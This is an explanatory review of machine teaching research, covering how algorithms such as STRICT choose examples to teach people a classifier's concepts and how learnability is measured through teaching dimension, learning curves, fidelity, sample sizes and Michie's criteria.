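# Machine teaching experiments as a test of whether humans can learn model concepts

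## What is a machine teaching experiment, and what could it show about a model's concept?

In machine teaching, an algorithm chooses examples so that a learner acquires a concept the teacher already has. The learner can be another program, but in experiments with people it is a human volunteer, and the concept is a way of sorting things into categories, such as butterflies by species or retinal scans by disease. Computer scientists designed most of these experiments to train people faster, but they can also help show whether a person can learn to sort things the way a trained model does.

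The machine is usually a classifier, a program that takes an input such as a photograph and returns a category. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks. Developers feed the network thousands of labelled images and adjust its numerical weights until its answers mostly match the labels. These labels, usually called the ground truth, come from experts or records. The network's model concept is the rule it actually uses to sort images once trained. In a good classifier, the model concept agrees with the ground truth on most images, but not necessarily on all of them, and the two may rest on different evidence. A network for detecting an eye disease may rely on a texture that no textbook mentions, or on a quirk of one hospital's scanner.

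### Teaching compared with learning

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with a simple concept. Every item is a number between 0 and 1, and an item is positive if it is at or above a hidden threshold. A learner who receives random labelled numbers needs on the order of 1,000 of them to place the threshold within 0.001. In active learning, the learner picks the items and somebody else labels them. The learner can then halve the remaining interval each time by asking about its midpoint, and reach the same precision in about ten questions. A teacher who already knows the threshold can convey it to any precision with only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

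In active learning as engineers normally use it, the computer is the party that lacks the answers: it picks the images whose labels would help it most, and a human labels them. Machine teaching of people turns this round. The computer has the correct labels and the human studies, as Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) put it in *Becoming the Expert*. (Usage varies. Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022), in *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching*, apply the term to humans who train a model, which is the opposite direction.)

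Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's task as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{D}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat{\theta}) + \eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\theta} = \text{Learner}(D)$$

*D* is the teaching set, the labeled examples the learner sees. $\hat{\theta}$ is the rule the learner has after studying *D*. Teaching risk measures how far that rule falls short of the target, teaching cost measures the burden of the examples (often just their number), and η sets the relative weight of the two.

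The constraint is the difficult part, because the teacher has to assume how this particular learner turns examples into a rule. This assumption is called a learner model. The two-example lesson works for a learner who always adopts a threshold consistent with everything seen so far, but it can fail badly with others. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that fits a straight line through the origin but always shrinks the slope towards zero. One accurate example teaches this learner the wrong slope, so the teacher has to exaggerate the example to teach the right slope. People forget, lose interest and have their own habits, so the number of examples a person needs can differ greatly from the teaching dimension, which is the smallest number that suffices for a learner who never errs or forgets.

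A teacher who already has a concept may still need examples to convey it. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but can't copy that ability directly into a student's head, so she has to choose rocks to show the student. They add that a teacher may know everything about how a target behaves without being able to state it compactly. Researchers with a trained classifier are in much the same position, because they can get its answer for any image but can't write down its rule.

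### What happens in an experiment

Johns and colleagues recruited their learners on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants in the butterfly condition were first told that there were five categories to learn. For each image, they clicked the category it seemed to belong to and then saw the right answer. The researchers excluded anyone who reported even moderate familiarity with the categories, so the first click was a guess. After 15 rounds, participants classified 50 new butterflies without feedback. The score on this second phase, the held-out test, is the result of the experiment.

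These lessons are short. When Johns and colleagues tried teaching sequences of more than 40 images, people grew bored and dropped out. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) used 20 teaching images and 20 test images, with about 40 people for each combination of material and teaching method. The materials were butterflies, retinal scans and handwritten Chinese characters. Some learners saw only the correct category after each guess. Others also saw a highlight of the image regions that most influenced a network's classification. The highlight alternated with the plain image every half second.

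The test has to use new images because people can learn the teaching images without learning the categories, as one comparison group in the 2015 experiment did. Its members repeatedly saw the same few images, the most central example of each category. They seemed to do well during teaching, but on the held-out test they averaged 58% across the four sets of material, against 67% for people who had studied randomly chosen images.

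A test score means little without a comparison, and the right comparison depends on what one wants to find out. If the question is whether people can learn the category at all, the natural comparison is with people who had no teaching or, failing that, with the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 20% for five equally common categories. Accuracy minus that rate is the margin above chance. An untaught group is the safer choice because anyone who can already recognise a monarch butterfly starts above 20%. If the question is whether the algorithm picks good examples, the right comparison is with learners who received the same number of random examples, and preferably also with learners taught by a rival algorithm.

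Engineers mostly want to know how well the algorithm works, and neither the 2015 nor the 2018 experiment had an untaught group. This matters when the results are used to judge whether people can learn a concept. In the 2018 butterfly task, learners scored 65% after seeing random images without highlights and 68% with the full method, which used chosen images and highlights. The algorithm added little, but the result is rather encouraging evidence about the category, since learners made most of their improvement over guessing with just 20 random images. Conversely, an algorithm may beat random selection by a wide margin on a concept that hardly anyone learns well.

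### What the learner is supposed to learn

A machine teaching experiment can try to teach people the ground-truth labels, the model's own predictions, or a single feature inside the model. This choice determines what a good score is evidence of, but reports do not always make it prominent.

Both of the image experiments above taught the ground truth, and neither scored learners against a neural network's answers. Each used a network only in a supporting role. Johns and colleagues used one to measure how alike two images were, so that the algorithm could estimate how a learner who had seen one image would judge another. Mac Aodha and colleagues used theirs to provide a feature space (a numerical representation in which similar images lie close together), the candidate rules a learner might be considering, and the highlights.

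The 2018 design widens the gap because, before choosing the teaching set, the researchers removed every training image that the best simple rule in their feature space got wrong. That rule and the experts therefore agreed on every image that could appear in the lesson, so the labels alone gave learners no reason to prefer one over the other. The two could disagree on the test images, where learners earned credit only for agreeing with the experts.

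A taught person's test accuracy can reveal little about whether they have learned the model's concept. In a two-category task, a network might classify 90% of the test images correctly and the person 80%. Their answers could match on as many as 90% of the images, if the person repeats all of the network's mistakes, or as few as 70%, if the two are never wrong on the same image. Researchers therefore have to measure this rate of agreement, called fidelity, separately from accuracy.

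Most image experiments give only indirect evidence about whether people can learn a model's concept. If people learn well from examples chosen with the help of a network's feature space, that space must have something in common with the way people see. But a person could tell two butterflies apart by a band on the wing while the network relies on the foliage behind them, and both could score well. Mac Aodha and colleagues thought it unlikely that their learners represented the images as the network did.

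To teach the model's own predictions, the experimenter labels each teaching image with the category the model assigns to it, even when the model is wrong, and scores the test by fidelity. A person who learns from these labels gets better at predicting the model but may get worse at the task. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reviews several earlier studies that are similar but use different materials. In one, from 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked people multiple-choice questions about a rule-based classifier's decision boundaries. People answered faster and more accurately when the rules were presented as an unordered set than as an ordered list. Those participants had the written rules in front of them, which is easier than inferring a rule from pictures.

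Instead of the whole concept, an experiment can teach a single feature, which is one pattern the network detects on the way to its answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, cites a project that extracted chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. It also cites an analysis of an image network that found previously unknown features of cell shape, which help to predict the proteins an immune cell produces. If people learn such a feature, part of the model's concept is learnable, though the rest may not be.

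### Michie's criteria

In 1988, before any of this work, the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for grading machine learning systems, which Muggleton and colleagues restate. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also states its hypotheses in symbolic form, for instance as logical rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than a person who studied only the training data.

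According to Muggleton and colleagues, nobody had documented a test of the ultra-strong criterion before their own, thirty years later, chiefly because the field had no working measure of whether a human had understood a hypothesis. They took theirs from the reading comprehension tests that schools give to children: let people study the material briefly, then score their answers to questions about it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the effect of a machine's explanation as a difference between two groups:

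$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_{h}$$

Here $\tau_{ex}$ is the mean score on new cases of people who studied the machine's explanation, and $\tau_{h}$ is the mean score of people who studied only the examples. The ultra-strong criterion requires $\tau_{ex} - \tau_{h}$ to be positive, with suitable statistical support. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) found that people did worse with some machine explanations than when they learned unaided.

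This comparison makes the ultra-strong criterion demanding, because people are good at learning from raw examples. It can also mislead about whether a concept is learnable. If people learn the concept from the data by themselves, the machine's lesson adds nothing and the system fails the criterion, even though the concept is learnable. A system can also pass when people remain far less accurate than the machine.

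Michie's scale is also awkward to apply to image networks. The ultra-strong criterion includes the strong one, and an image network does not produce its hypothesis in symbolic form, so read literally, the criterion excludes it however well people learn from it. Ai and colleagues drop the symbolic requirement and allow explanations in any format, including pictures. Experts can read, check and often simplify a mathematical proof written by a model, but a classifier's concept has no text to read, so people have to learn about it through the network's answers, its internal activity, or examples.

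### The motive: microscope AI

The practical reason to teach people such concepts is that they could then use what a model has learned without putting the model in charge of anything. This approach is usually called microscope AI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gave an early account of it, presented as Hubinger's own interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Olah was concerned that AI researchers seemed to have accepted that they must build agents, systems that act in the world on their own, despite the dangers. The alternative was to train a model purely to predict, inspect what it had learned, and let people use those insights to decide how to act. Hubinger reports that Olah used Google Translate as an example. An ordinary user gets translations from it, whereas a microscope would give access to the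 knowledge of language that the system contains.

Hubinger's later *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) reduces the plan to two steps. First, developers train a predictive model on the data they want to understand, and use transparency tools to check that it is not carrying out any optimisation of its own. Second, they use similar tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and use what they find to guide human decisions.

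That last step assumes that people can understand the knowledge, and Olah had doubts about this. According to Hubinger, he expected the concepts inside networks to become clearer as models improved, up to roughly human-level performance, and then to become "quite alien", still crisp but no longer shared by people. If he is right, the concepts most worth extracting, those that go beyond what experts know, would tend to be the hardest to teach. Researchers can test this with machine teaching, by taking a concept from a model, teaching it to people, and seeing whether they can apply it to new cases.

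Olah also thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and much of the recent work on AI for science has gone into agents. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, surveys systems that form hypotheses and choose and run their own experiments. King still wants these systems to teach scientists, and asks evaluators to test whether scientists can use a system's discovery to make predictions or solve problems that were beyond them before. King equates this with Michie's ultra-strong criterion and names a controlled study of human performance as the strong evidence for it.

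## How do the number of examples and the accuracy reached measure learnability?

A teaching experiment yields two main numbers: how many examples people needed and how accurate they became. Theory puts a floor under the first. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined the teaching dimension of a set of candidate concepts *C* as

$$td(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

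Here $\mathcal{T}(c)$ contains every sequence of labelled examples that fits *c* and no other concept in *C*, and $|T|$ is the length of a sequence. The formula gives the number of examples needed to teach the hardest concept in *C* when each concept is taught with the shortest sequence that singles it out. The sequence has to work for any learner who never holds a concept that contradicts an example already seen. Goldman and Kearns required this to prevent collusion, in which teacher and learner could agree in advance that showing image 37 means "the answer is concept 37".

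### A cut-off among 100 images

Suppose 100 images run in order from spiky shapes to smooth ones, and a cut-off divides them into two categories. A teacher needs only two examples, the images on either side of the cut-off. A learner who chooses which images to ask about, halving the possibilities each time, needs about seven, because there are 99 possible cut-offs. Goldman and Kearns point out that asking never takes fewer examples than the best teaching, because any set of questions that identifies the concept would also have worked as a lesson. A learner who receives random images has to wait until both neighbours of the cut-off appear, which takes 67 images on average if none repeats.

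Those figures are for finding the cut-off exactly. If 95% accuracy is good enough, a flawless learner who always guesses the middle of the remaining gap needs about three questions, or about eight random images. Teaching still takes two examples, so its advantage over random images shrinks from 2 against 67 to 2 against 8. The number of examples therefore means little without the accuracy the learner reached.

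The teaching dimension also depends on which rival concepts the learner is considering. Goldman and Kearns give a case in which one concept makes every image positive, and each of the others makes every image positive except one. With 100 images, the teacher has to show all of them to teach the first concept, because each image rules out only one rival. If that concept is removed, the teacher needs only one example, the exception, to teach any of the others.

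This makes the teaching dimension most useful when the learner is a program. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, asked 24 people to teach a robot that a "house" is a pink triangle above a square. Three of the six features mattered, and the theoretical minimum was five examples: two houses that differ in every irrelevant feature, then three non-houses that each change one relevant feature. Most volunteers stopped before the robot had narrowed its options to one rule. Cakmak and Thomaz could measure this because they had written the robot's list of candidate rules, but nobody has such a list for a person looking at retinal scans.

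### Why people need more than the minimum

In *Human Active Learning* (2008), Castro, Kalish and colleagues gave 33 students the cut-off task. The shapes were alien eggs, numbered from 0 (spiky) to 1 (smooth). Spiky eggs mostly hatched snakes and smooth ones mostly hatched birds, and the students had to find the point where this changed. Two eggs had to differ by about 0.06 before people noticed. In a row of 100 images, that is about six steps, so the two images in the ideal two-example lesson would look the same to a person but have different labels.

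Students who chose their own eggs improved in the way the theory predicts, but far more slowly. When all the labels were correct, their error halved about every 22 examples, while the theoretical bound on a good algorithm's error halves every two examples. Students who saw random eggs also fell short of the theory. When 10% or 20% of the labels were false, their error showed no significant decline over 45 examples.

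Examples near the boundary can be hard for people to learn from, even when they can see the differences. Basu and Christensen (2013), in *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, had 13 people sort drawings of mushrooms that varied in three features. They scored 53.6% after studying the examples closest to the boundary, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 71.7% after studying random examples. They also complained bitterly about the boundary lesson. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, noted that on the cut-off task, teaching based on the teaching dimension conflicts with the familiar advice to start with easy cases, which lie far from the boundary.

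People also settle for rules that are too simple. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 207 people learned to sort eight cartoon bugs as good or bad. One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the eight. Participants saw each bug 30 times and were shown the correct answer after every guess, although a learner with a perfect memory would need to see each bug only once. Among those who saw the bugs in a random mix throughout, 44% ended up following the full pattern, while 30% were still using the one-feature rule.

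Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, found that teaching designed for error-free learners can easily fail with real ones. Instead of requiring learners to identify the rule exactly, they looked for the smallest set of examples that brings a learner's expected error below a chosen tolerance, which is closer to what an experiment can check. Their learner model also allows people to return to a rule that an example has already contradicted, but the answer still depends on that model being right.

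### Learning curves

Experimenters can avoid the learner model by measuring a learning curve, which plots accuracy on the held-out test after *n* examples. They can summarise the curve by the number of examples people need to reach a set accuracy, say 80%, and by the accuracy at which it flattens. If the curve climbs slowly to 95%, people can learn the concept but need many examples. A curve that jumps to 70% and stays there suggests that they have learned only part of it, though a poor lesson can also cause the plateau.

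To draw the curve, researchers have to test separate groups after different numbers of examples, or test the same people several times without feedback. A single test at the end, like the one Mac Aodha and colleagues gave after 20 images, provides only one point. If many learners never reach the set accuracy, the number of examples they need is undefined. Cakmak and Thomaz had this problem with their robot, so they used its average performance over the first five examples instead, which amounts to the area under the start of the curve.

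Averages can hide what individuals did. In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025), 91 people practised a visual categorisation task. Forty reached 80% correct, four of them from the start, while the accuracy of the other 51 did not change significantly over four blocks of practice. Averaging two such groups gives a gradual improvement that almost nobody in either group showed. Individual learning curves may not be gradual. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review mostly about machine learning, notes that human curves also seem to change abruptly at times. Researchers should therefore report how many people reached the standard as well as the mean accuracy.

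Accuracy during teaching is a misleading learning curve when an algorithm controls the difficulty of the examples. In *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024), learners saw easy, digitally enhanced images first and harder, unaltered ones later. Their accuracy rose and then declined as the images got harder, yet they beat the control group on the final test.

Accuracy can also overstate what people have learned. Rubruck and colleagues gave one group many exceptions at the start and none in the last block of training, so anyone using the one-feature rule could get that whole block right. On the final test, where a quarter of the bugs were exceptions, 57% of the group followed the one-feature rule and only 19% followed the full pattern.

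Guesses made during teaching can even reflect trust in the teacher. Castro and colleagues showed six students eggs that an algorithm had chosen so that they converged on the cut-off. When many labels were false, this group located the cut-off better than students who picked their own eggs. But nearly everyone in the group had noticed the convergence and placed their guess at or near the latest egg. Castro and colleagues doubted that these students had learned the cut-off at all.

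### Several readings of one result

Suppose a test has four equally common categories, so guessing scores 25%. Controls who studied random examples score 45%, and people taught by an algorithm score 60%. The gain is 15 percentage points. It can also be reported as a 75% increase in the margin above chance, which rose from 20 points to 35, or as a 27% reduction in the 55-point gap between the controls and a perfect score. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "a gain of 75%" will probably imagine a gain much larger than 15 points.

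The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Talbot and colleagues reported their gains as percentage increases in the margin above chance. By that measure, their method helped more with skin lesions (72%) than with moths (58%), but it raised accuracy by about 9 points for lesions and 13 for moths. The percentage is larger for lesions because the control group had learned so little about them, scoring 38%, only 13 points above chance.

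Gains of any kind measure the teaching method. For learnability, the more useful figure is how much of the possible margin people attained:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{100\% - \text{chance}}$$

In the invented example, the corrected score is 47% for the taught group and 27% for the controls. The correction also allows a rough comparison between tasks, since 60% accuracy is far above chance with four categories but only slightly above it with two. However, 100% may be the wrong ceiling if the model itself is right only 80% of the time or if experts disagree about the labels, because no learner could then reach it.

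### What one test score leaves out

Fidelity, like accuracy, needs a baseline. In the earlier two-category task, the network is right on 90% of images and the person on 80%. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 72% of images and both wrong on 2%, so they will agree on 74%. A fidelity of 74% is therefore no evidence that the person has learned anything about the model beyond what follows from the correct labels.

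The informative images are those on which the model and the ground truth disagree. On these, a person who has learned the model's concept will usually share its mistakes, while a person who has learned only the ground truth usually won't. If the network is 90% accurate, a random test of 40 images contains about four of them, so the experimenter has to add more on purpose. In Zhu and colleagues' formula for machine teaching, the teaching risk can measure either the distance from a target model or the errors on a set of test items.

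Most of the experiments described so far tested people within minutes of teaching them. Talbot and colleagues, for example, gave 128 training trials and then 40 test trials in the same session. A good score straight after a lesson shows that people can hold the concept briefly, but they have to retain it to use a model's knowledge in their own work. Measuring retention requires a second test days or weeks later, preferably with new images so that the first test does not serve as practice.

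Transfer is the ability to apply the concept to images from a new source, such as another hospital or camera. Talbot and colleagues took their skin lesion images from a collection that showed mostly pale skin, and they warn that melanoma tends to look different on darker skin. Testing learners on images from the same collection can't show whether they would recognise melanoma on darker skin. Transfer matters particularly for model concepts because a network may rely on a quirk of one scanner. A person who learns the same quirk will score well on both accuracy and fidelity until the images come from a different machine.

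The number of examples also does not fully measure the time and effort that learning takes. Zhu and colleagues note that some examples burden a human student more than others. An example with an explanation takes longer to study than one with only a label. In the moth task of Talbot and colleagues, both groups completed the same number of training trials, but the controls took 14 minutes on average and the taught group took 11.

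### Human Rademacher complexity

So far the measures concern one concept at a time. Zhu, Rogers and Gibson (2009), in *Human Rademacher Complexity*, measured something more general, how readily people find a rule for labels that have none. They borrowed the quantity from learning theory:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\ \sup_{f \in F}\ \left|\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right|\ \right]$$

The $x_i$ are *n* randomly chosen items, the $\sigma_i$ are labels of +1 or −1 assigned by coin flip, and *F* is the set of rules a person could come up with. The expression between the bars measures how well a rule *f* matches the random labels, and "sup" means taking the value for the best-matching rule. *R* is 2 if people can fit any random labels perfectly, and close to 0 if they can hardly fit them.

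Nobody can list the rules in *F*, so Zhu, Rogers and Gibson assumed that people use the best rule they can find, and measured how well it worked. They gave each of 80 students a sheet of 5, 10, 20 or 40 items, which were either computer-generated shapes or English words. They had labelled each item A or B at random, but didn't tell the students this. After three minutes of study and ten arithmetic problems to clear short-term memory, the students labelled the same items in a new order.

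As expected, the students fitted long lists less well than short ones. With five items, nine out of ten students offered a rule for the meaningless labels, such as whether a shape faced downward. With 40 items, about half suspected that the labels were random. With 10 or more items, the students fitted words significantly better than shapes, because words gave them more material to use. One student turned five words into a story about a queen in a meadow and a grenade, in which the label B meant "before" the explosion and A meant "after".

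It would be easy to take *R* for a measure of which labellings people can learn, but it is a measure of how flexible they are with a given kind of material. High flexibility brings a danger of overfitting, which means finding a rule that suits the examples and fails on new cases. Learning theory limits the damage: with 95% probability, the error rate on new items exceeds the error rate on the studied items by no more than

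$$\frac{R}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

Zhu, Rogers and Gibson tested this limit on error rates with 40 more students and real categories, and it held for every student. In some conditions the limit was almost certain to hold. For five words, *R* was 1.76 and the limit was 1.43, but an error rate can't exceed 1. For 40 shapes the limit was about 0.34, which does rule out higher error rates.

The same follow-up shows why *R* can't be used to tell whether a particular concept is learnable. One group sorted shapes by a single cut-off, and another had to learn that the middle of the range formed one category and both ends the other. *R* is identical for the two tasks because the shapes are the same. After 40 examples, the students made about 5% errors on new shapes in the first task and 19% in the second, though these averages are rough because each group had only five students. People do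 not always fall far short of the theoretical best. In the cut-off task, they averaged 11% errors after five random shapes, while a flawless reasoner would have averaged about 8%.

For machine teaching, *R* is most useful as a warning about small teaching sets. People who see five labelled images from a rich domain will nearly always find some rule that fits, but their confidence in that rule doesn't show that it is the model's.

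### How many learners and test items?

Many comparisons between teaching methods turn on a few percentage points, and small experiments can't detect differences of that size. Two things blur the result: people differ in ability, and a short test measures each person imprecisely. For two separate groups, the usual approximation for the number of learners needed in each is

$$N \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left(s^2 + p(1-p)/m\right)}{d^2}$$

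Here *d* is the gain to be detected, *p* the typical accuracy, *m* the number of test items and *s* the standard deviation of true ability between people. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the conventional 5% significance level. For a gain of 5 points at an accuracy of around 60%, the formula gives these group sizes:

| Test items per person | Ability varies by 10 points | Ability varies by 15 points |
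|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 140 per group | about 220 per group |
| 40 | about 100 per group | about 180 per group |
| 100 | about 80 per group | about 160 per group |

Longer tests help only up to a point, because they don't reduce the differences between people, which are large when some learners grasp the category and others never do. Counting every answer as an independent observation is a common mistake. It would suggest that 38 people per group with 40 items each are enough, when at least 100 per group are needed.

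Talbot and colleagues used roughly 30 people per condition and 40 test items. By the same formula, an experiment of that size can reliably detect gains of about 9 to 12 points. That was enough for the 13-point gain they found with moths, but an experiment of that size would often miss a 5-point gain.

Giving each person two lessons, one by each method, removes much of the effect of differences in ability from the comparison. Basu and Christensen did this in their main experiment. Each lesson taught a different boundary and was followed by 20 test items. Their published statistics imply that the difference between a person's two scores had a standard deviation of between 12 and 23 points, much of it noise from the short tests. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 100 people. They had 11 to 16 people per comparison, so the two methods that showed no significant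 effect may still have had a modest one.

The safest way to choose a sample size is to run a pilot and simulate the full experiment from its data. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026) describes this for a study of children aged five to seven. Simulations based on 13 pilot participants indicated that 21 children would give at least a 90% chance of detecting each effect, and the researchers tested 24. A sample this small was enough because each child learned six categories and classified 12 new items per category, and because the simulations assumed effects as large as those in the pilot. A pilot of 13 can easily overstate an effect, so a researcher who cares about gains as small as 5 points should simulate a 5-point gain, whatever the pilot found.

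## How does an algorithm choose a fixed teaching sequence?

A fixed teaching sequence is a list of examples that an algorithm chooses before the lesson and that every learner sees, whatever they answer. An adaptive teacher instead uses the learner's answers to decide what to show next. Singla and colleagues published a fixed method called STRICT in 2014, and Mac Aodha and colleagues later built on it. STRICT was originally meant to train crowd workers to label photographs for citizen science projects such as the bird survey eBird.

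STRICT takes a set of correctly labelled images, a list of rules learners might be using, and a prior, which gives the probability that a learner holds each rule before the lesson. It returns a short list of images to show. The easiest way to see how it chooses them is to start with the older method it was meant to replace.

### Teaching a learner who never errs

Suppose there are four images, A to D, and four candidate rules for sorting them into two categories. The target rule, h\*, labels all four images correctly. Rule h1 is wrong on A and B, h2 is wrong on B, and h3 is wrong on C. Before the lesson, a learner is equally likely to hold any of the four rules. An image contradicts a rule if the rule gives it the wrong label.

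If learners drop a contradicted rule at once and never return to it, the teacher only has to find images that together contradict every wrong rule. Image B eliminates h1 and h2, and C eliminates h3, so two images are enough.

Goldman and Kearns showed that this is the same problem as set cover. Each image corresponds to the set of rules it contradicts, and the teacher wants the fewest sets that together contain every wrong rule. Set cover is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The usual approach is a greedy algorithm, which picks the image that contradicts the most rules, then the image that contradicts the most of those remaining, and so on. Goldman and Kearns cite a proof that the greedy list is longer than the shortest one by at most a logarithmic factor. In an earlier paper, *On Actively Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic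 and colleagues describe a version that eliminates as much prior probability as possible at each step, and note that no efficient algorithm can do better under standard assumptions. More recently, *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) proves limits for a related greedy procedure that adds several labelled examples at a time.

### The learner that STRICT assumes

STRICT replaces the flawless learner with one who holds a single rule at a time. This learner draws a first rule from the prior, $P_0$, and keeps it as long as the labels agree with it. When a label contradicts the rule, the learner jumps to a new one, drawn at random from the distribution

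$$P_t(h) = \frac{w_t(h)}{\sum_{g} w_t(g)}, \qquad w_t(h) = P_0(h)\prod_{s \in M_t(h)} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,h(x_s)\,y_s}}$$

Here $w_t(h)$ is the weight of rule *h* after *t* images, and $M_t(h)$ is the list of rounds in which the rule gave the wrong label. The image shown in round *s* is $x_s$, and $y_s$ is its correct label, +1 or −1. Each rule gives an image a score, $h(x)$. The sign of the score is the rule's label, and its size is the rule's confidence. Each mistake lowers a rule's weight, and correct answers leave it unchanged. Dividing by the total then makes the weights add up to 1.

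The parameter α sets how much weight a rule loses for a confident mistake. With α = 2, a rule that is confidently wrong, with $h(x)\,y = -1$, keeps 12% of its weight, while one that is barely wrong, with $h(x)\,y = -0.1$, keeps 45%. If α is close to 0, every mistake roughly halves the weight, however confident the rule was. As α goes to infinity, contradicted rules lose all their weight, so the model reduces to the flawless learner.

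Some psychological evidence supports a learner of this kind. In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) asked adults and preschoolers to work out how coloured blocks make each other light up or activate a machine, and recorded their guesses after each new piece of evidence. The guesses were consistent with a learner who keeps a hypothesis until the evidence goes against it and then samples another. The experimenters could list every hypothesis because each task had at most 16, but this is much harder to do for photographs of moths.

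### From expected error to a greedy rule

The teacher wants the learner to make few mistakes. If *S* is the set of images shown, the learner's expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_L \mid S] = \sum_{h} P(h \mid S)\,\mathrm{err}(h, h^*)$$

where $P(h \mid S)$ is the probability of rule *h* after the lesson, from the formula above, and $\mathrm{err}(h,h^*)$ is the fraction of the teaching images on which *h* disagrees with the target. In the four-image example, h1 has an error of 50%, and h2 and h3 have errors of 25%, so the expected error before the lesson is 25%. The ideal lesson is the smallest *S* that brings the expected error down to a chosen tolerance ε.

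Singla and colleagues proved that finding this lesson is NP-hard by showing that it includes set cover as a special case. In any set-cover problem, each element to be covered can be represented by a wrong rule, and each set by an image that contradicts exactly the rules in that set. If α is infinite and ε is so small that even one surviving wrong rule would exceed it, the shortest lesson is the smallest cover. A fast method for finding shortest lessons would therefore also solve set cover fast. Trying every possibility is impractical even for small lessons, since there are about 150 trillion ways to choose 9 images out of 160.

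The shortcut of adding whichever image lowers the expected error most can overlook useful images, because when one rule loses weight, rescaling passes that weight to all the others, including wrong ones. For example, if the teacher shows image C first, h3 loses weight, but the expected error stays at 25% because h3 was exactly as inaccurate as the average rule. The shortcut therefore gives C no value as a first image, even though C is the only image that can discredit h3.

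STRICT therefore maximises a substitute, or surrogate, that leaves out the rescaling:

$$F(S) = \sum_{h}\bigl(P_0(h) - w(h \mid S)\bigr)\,\mathrm{err}(h,h^*)$$

Here $w(h \mid S)$ is the weight that rule *h* has left after the lesson, before any rescaling.

*F* adds up the weight the lesson removes from each wrong rule, counting rules that make more errors more heavily. This function is submodular, meaning that an image never adds more to a lesson than it would to a shorter lesson contained in it. Greedy selection works well on submodular functions, and after *k* choices it reaches at least 63% of the best value that any *k* images could give. It is also quick, needing about 1,400 evaluations of *F* to pick 9 images out of 160.

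STRICT keeps adding images until

$$F(S) \geq \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_L] - P_0(h^*)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_L]$ is the expected error before teaching. Once *F* reaches this level, the expected error is certain to be within the tolerance.

### STRICT on the four images

Let α = 2. Image A contradicts h1 strongly, with a score of −1. Image B contradicts both h1 and h2, but weakly, with a score of −0.1. Suppose that C contradicts h3 strongly. The first image then scores

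$$F(A) = 0.25 \times (1 - 0.119) \times 0.5 = 0.110$$

$$F(B) = 0.25 \times (1 - 0.450) \times (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.103$$

| Image | Rules it contradicts | Score with α = 2 | Score for an error-free learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | h1, strongly | 0.110 | 0.125 |
| B | h1 and h2, weakly | 0.103 | 0.188 |
| C | h3, strongly | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| D | none | 0 | 0 |

STRICT picks A. A teacher that assumes an error-free learner picks B, because B contradicts more rules and such a learner rejects a rule after any contradiction, however weak.

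After A, the value of B falls from 0.103 to 0.043, because h1 has already lost most of its weight. STRICT therefore shows C next. After A and C, the formula gives an expected error of 15% for the learner. The error-free teacher shows B and then C, and stops because only the target is left under its model of the learner. If the learner really has α = 2, the expected error after that lesson is 18%.

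The stopping rule can require more examples than necessary. With a tolerance of 20%, *F* has to reach 0.20, which happens only after STRICT has shown A, C and B. The learner formula gives an expected error of 18% after A alone, which is already within the tolerance.

STRICT also tends to start with clear examples and move on to borderline ones, because clear examples reduce the weight of the rules they contradict by more. The set-cover teacher tends to start with hard cases, and people learned poorly from that order in Basu and Christensen's mushroom experiment. But STRICT's formula doesn't favor going from easy to hard. The final weights depend only on which images the learner has seen, so the same images in reverse would give the same expected error.

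### The two theorems

The first theorem compares STRICT with the best possible lesson. Let OPT(ε) be the size of the smallest set of images that brings the expected error down to ε. STRICT then stops with an expected error of at most ε after showing no more than

$$\mathrm{OPT}\!\left(\frac{P_0(h^*)\,\varepsilon}{2}\right)\,\ln\frac{1}{P_0(h^*)\,\varepsilon}$$

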